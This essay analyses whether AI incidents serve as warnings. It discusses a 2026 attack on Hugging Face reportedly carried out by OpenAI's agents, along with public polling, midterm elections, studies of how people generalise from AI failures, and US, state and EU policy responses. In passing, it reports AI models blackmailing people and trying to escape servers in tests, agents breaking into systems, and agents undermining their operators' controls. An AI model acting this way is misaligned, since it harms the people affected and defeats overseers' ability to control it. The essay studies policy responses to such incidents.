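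In laboratory tests, AI models have tried to blackmail people and to escape from servers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the response as more or less "a collective shrug" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The attempts were rare and happened in contrived conditions, so people could dismiss them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to ignore each slightly more competent attempt in the same way.

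Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. They think an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19, arguing that the mere possibility of a laboratory leak should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments on viruses. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and in August 2025 that research continued largely unrestricted around the world. COVID-19 is an imperfect comparison for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI confirmed that its own agents carried out the attack, whereas the cause of the pandemic is still unsettled.

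Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way a small disaster might lead to strong action. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reason to do it. Politicians who already wanted to stop the development of superintelligence could use an AI disaster in the same way. German opponents of nuclear power were in a similar position after Fukushima.

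Pessimists have turned these arguments into a list of conditions for an effective warning. The incident has to happen early enough for people to act on it. It should be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must recognise that AI caused it, and it must turn them against AI development rather than make them want more AI for protection. Finally, somebody needs to have a policy ready.

The attack on Hugging Face met some of these conditions. OpenAI admitted its agents' role within days, and members of Congress already had a draft bill on advanced AI. The attack was also sudden, although the steady disclosures that followed may have got people used to such news. It was probably weakest as a shock, because nobody died when the agents broke into computer systems.

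### Why a warning might work

People who take the more hopeful view point out that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong. An official who acts on a forecast accepts definite drawbacks for an uncertain benefit. After an incident, campaigners can ask officials to respond to something that has already happened, and proposals that once looked impossible, such as compulsory outside checks, become easier to discuss.

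People who hold this view also expect many incidents. Companies replace their models often, and a model can be excellent at one task and poor at the next, so it may well try something harmful and fail. People with this view don't assume that a good response will follow, so some want to plan the response in advance.

Others value accidents mainly because engineers can study them, as they study plane crashes, whether or not voters notice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI developers cannot yet do this well. NASA traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 to a probable wiring fault near a leaking coolant line, and later redesigned the spacecraft. But when a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developer retrains it without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. The causes OpenAI identified for the July attack were mostly conditions under which the model worked,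 such as impossible tasks, and don't explain what happened inside it.

### Opinion before and after the attack

To find out whether the attack changed people's minds, pollsters need to have asked the same question before and after July 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but both polls came after the attack. The difference could also be chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 4 points (3 × √2).

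Three other polls allow better comparisons over time. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters that repeated questions from August 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from March. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, compares results from October and the previous December in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

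| What people said | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same (August 2025) | 62% (October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | About the same (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October) |
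| They want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October) |

People's belief that AI is dangerous hardly changed, but three times as many came to see it as a priority. This differs from dismissal, in which neither should rise, and from overreaction, in which fear should jump. Many Americans already thought that AI could get out of control, so they may have learned little from an example about whether it was possible and more about how soon they needed to deal with it.

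None of these questions covered whether people expected another attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the answers don't show whether people considered it a one-off. Someone could expect many more break-ins and still doubt that AI threatens humankind. The rise in concern about military targets may have little to do with the incidents.

The attack may not have caused the rise in priority either. In Navigator Research's polls, 11 per cent named AI as a top-five issue in August and 16 per cent in September. The share rose by 4 points in the eight months that included the attack and by 10 points in the next two. If the July news alone had driven the increase, more of it should have appeared by August. Further incidents came to light in September, but an Anthropic researcher also resigned that month over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and AI companies called for slower development. In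 the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news of those calls. The midterm election campaign was also under way.

### What people want done

Other polls asked their questions only once, so they cannot show whether opinion changed, and their results depend a good deal on the answer options people were given. In a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

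In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of people thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and 32 per cent were unsure or did not answer. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Together, these groups made up 77 per cent, close to the 81 per cent who favoured slowing down among people who gave Reuters/Ipsos an opinion. The headline result of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also shows a preference for slowing over stopping.

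In the same Quinnipiac survey, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Majority support for regulation predates the summer's events. In December 2025, seven months before the attack, 60 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation, and the share had risen by only 6 points by October.

Even after a summer of cases in which AI agents acted on their own, 52 per cent of people surveyed by Quinnipiac worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents. Someone in the larger group may accept that the attack could happen again and still want the government to deal with criminals first.

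### The November elections

Polls seem to conflict on whether these concerns affected votes in the midterm elections. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm found that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 per cent.

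Both figures can be right, because a voter who cares most about prices, then healthcare, then AI can call AI a major factor without ranking it first. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which house the computers AI companies rely on and had become a local issue in many places. The 1 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that concern had faded since October, when Navigator asked people for their top five issues.

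Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, including an outright ban in Ohio. These binding decisions hurt the AI industry, but concern about AI incidents explains little of the vote. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A local ban also would not prevent an agent from breaking out of a test in a data centre elsewhere.

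### Judging all AI systems by one

Experiments suggest that the public tends to see one AI system's failure as a sign that others may fail too. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants about mistakes in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Some participants read that an AI system had made a mistake, and others that a person had. The first group was more inclined to expect another AI system to fail than the second group was to expect another person to fail. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

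In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis report two experiments on how people respond to an assistant's immoral behaviour. In the first, with 720 people, one assistant's behaviour lowered participants' moral opinion of all assistants of its kind, by about the same amount for chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. Participants still held an AI's bad behaviour against other AIs, but no longer held a human's against other humans.

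The tendency to see AI systems as alike is the opposite of the distancing through differencing that Cook and Woods described. To judge an AI incident a one-off, a person has to believe something sets the system or its circumstances apart. People who think AI systems are all much the same have little reason to believe that, and telling them that a company has withdrawn the faulty model may not reassure them about its next one.

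People will sometimes be right to generalise from one AI failure to other systems, since many products run on the same few models and several of the 2026 incidents happened in tests by one contractor. But a program that allocates benefits has little in common with an agent that attacks computer networks, so people may also generalise from a failure to systems that don't share its cause.

The experiments used short descriptions of invented or distant failures and measured opinions soon afterwards. If the effect were large and lasting outside the laboratory, the incidents of 2026 should have made people clearly more negative about AI in general, but the Quinnipiac figures barely changed. Perhaps most people had already made up their minds from earlier failures, or perhaps news reports affect people less than a story an experimenter asks them to read. Most participants were also outsiders to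 AI development. Engineers who build AI systems know of many differences between those systems, so they have more ways to explain a failure away.

### Voluntary federal measures

A government can act after an incident without acting because of it, as the origins of the American measures show.

| Measure | How it began | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | After the summer's incidents | Agreed in September, voluntary |
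| Federal practices for AI incidents | 2025 action plan and a workshop in May 2026 | Published in October, voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft bill in June 2026 | Not passed, under revision |
| Utah's AI Transparency Act | Early 2026 | Failed, due to return |

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, accepted safety principles in the September accord. One is to work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. According to CNA, the accord specifies no consequences for companies that don't comply. It has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord. The incidents probably helped bring the accord about, but the companies' own calls for more oversight may have helped too.

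The October practices look even more like a response to the attack, but the agencies that issued them would probably have published some guidance without it. Three federal bodies (the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued the practices to help developers manage incidents during training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a year before the attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) records that NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order now tells agencies to use for AI.) The attack may still have influenced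 the final text.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act has the closest link to the attack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

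The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The bill also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI's research model was for internal use. In addition, the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this rule would exempt a released model until it had a year of large sales, even though unfamiliar kinds of failure seem most likely in new models. The federal practices do cover training and testing, so they fit the July attack better than the bill does, but they are voluntary and the bill would be binding.

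The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. It grew out of a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which was public more than a month before the attack (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and the new version would expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The incidents may have strengthened a measure already under way, though the Democrats' election victory also gave Trahan less need to compromise.

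Much of the argument over these bills is about whether the states or the federal government should make the rules, and it could last years even if politicians agree that another attack is likely. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from setting their own requirements for developers in areas such as incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which a technology industry representative wanted one national standard because different state rules are costly for companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying that three years was "a lifetime in AI".

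On the same day in October, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans, among other things, to respond rapidly to AI failures by assessing their causes and informing Congress. This plan suggests that its members did not think the July attack would be the last of its kind.

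In early December, Keith reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past opponents in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

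### States and the European Union

Some governments had rules on AI incidents before the summer of 2026. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but its category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, so it would not have included the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers wrote these rules before the first serious incidents and could not foresee exactly what form those incidents would take.

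Fiefia's bill in Utah also called for reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee unopposed in early 2026, but in February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

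Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. Because the basic proposal predates the incidents, the vote on it will be a rough test of whether they changed anything. If legislators pass much the same text that failed in February, the events of 2026 will be one likely reason, along with Fiefia's move to the state senate. The White House's position is less clear. It opposed a binding rule in February and chose a voluntary accord in September, which is consistent with taking the incidents seriously while still objecting to regulation.
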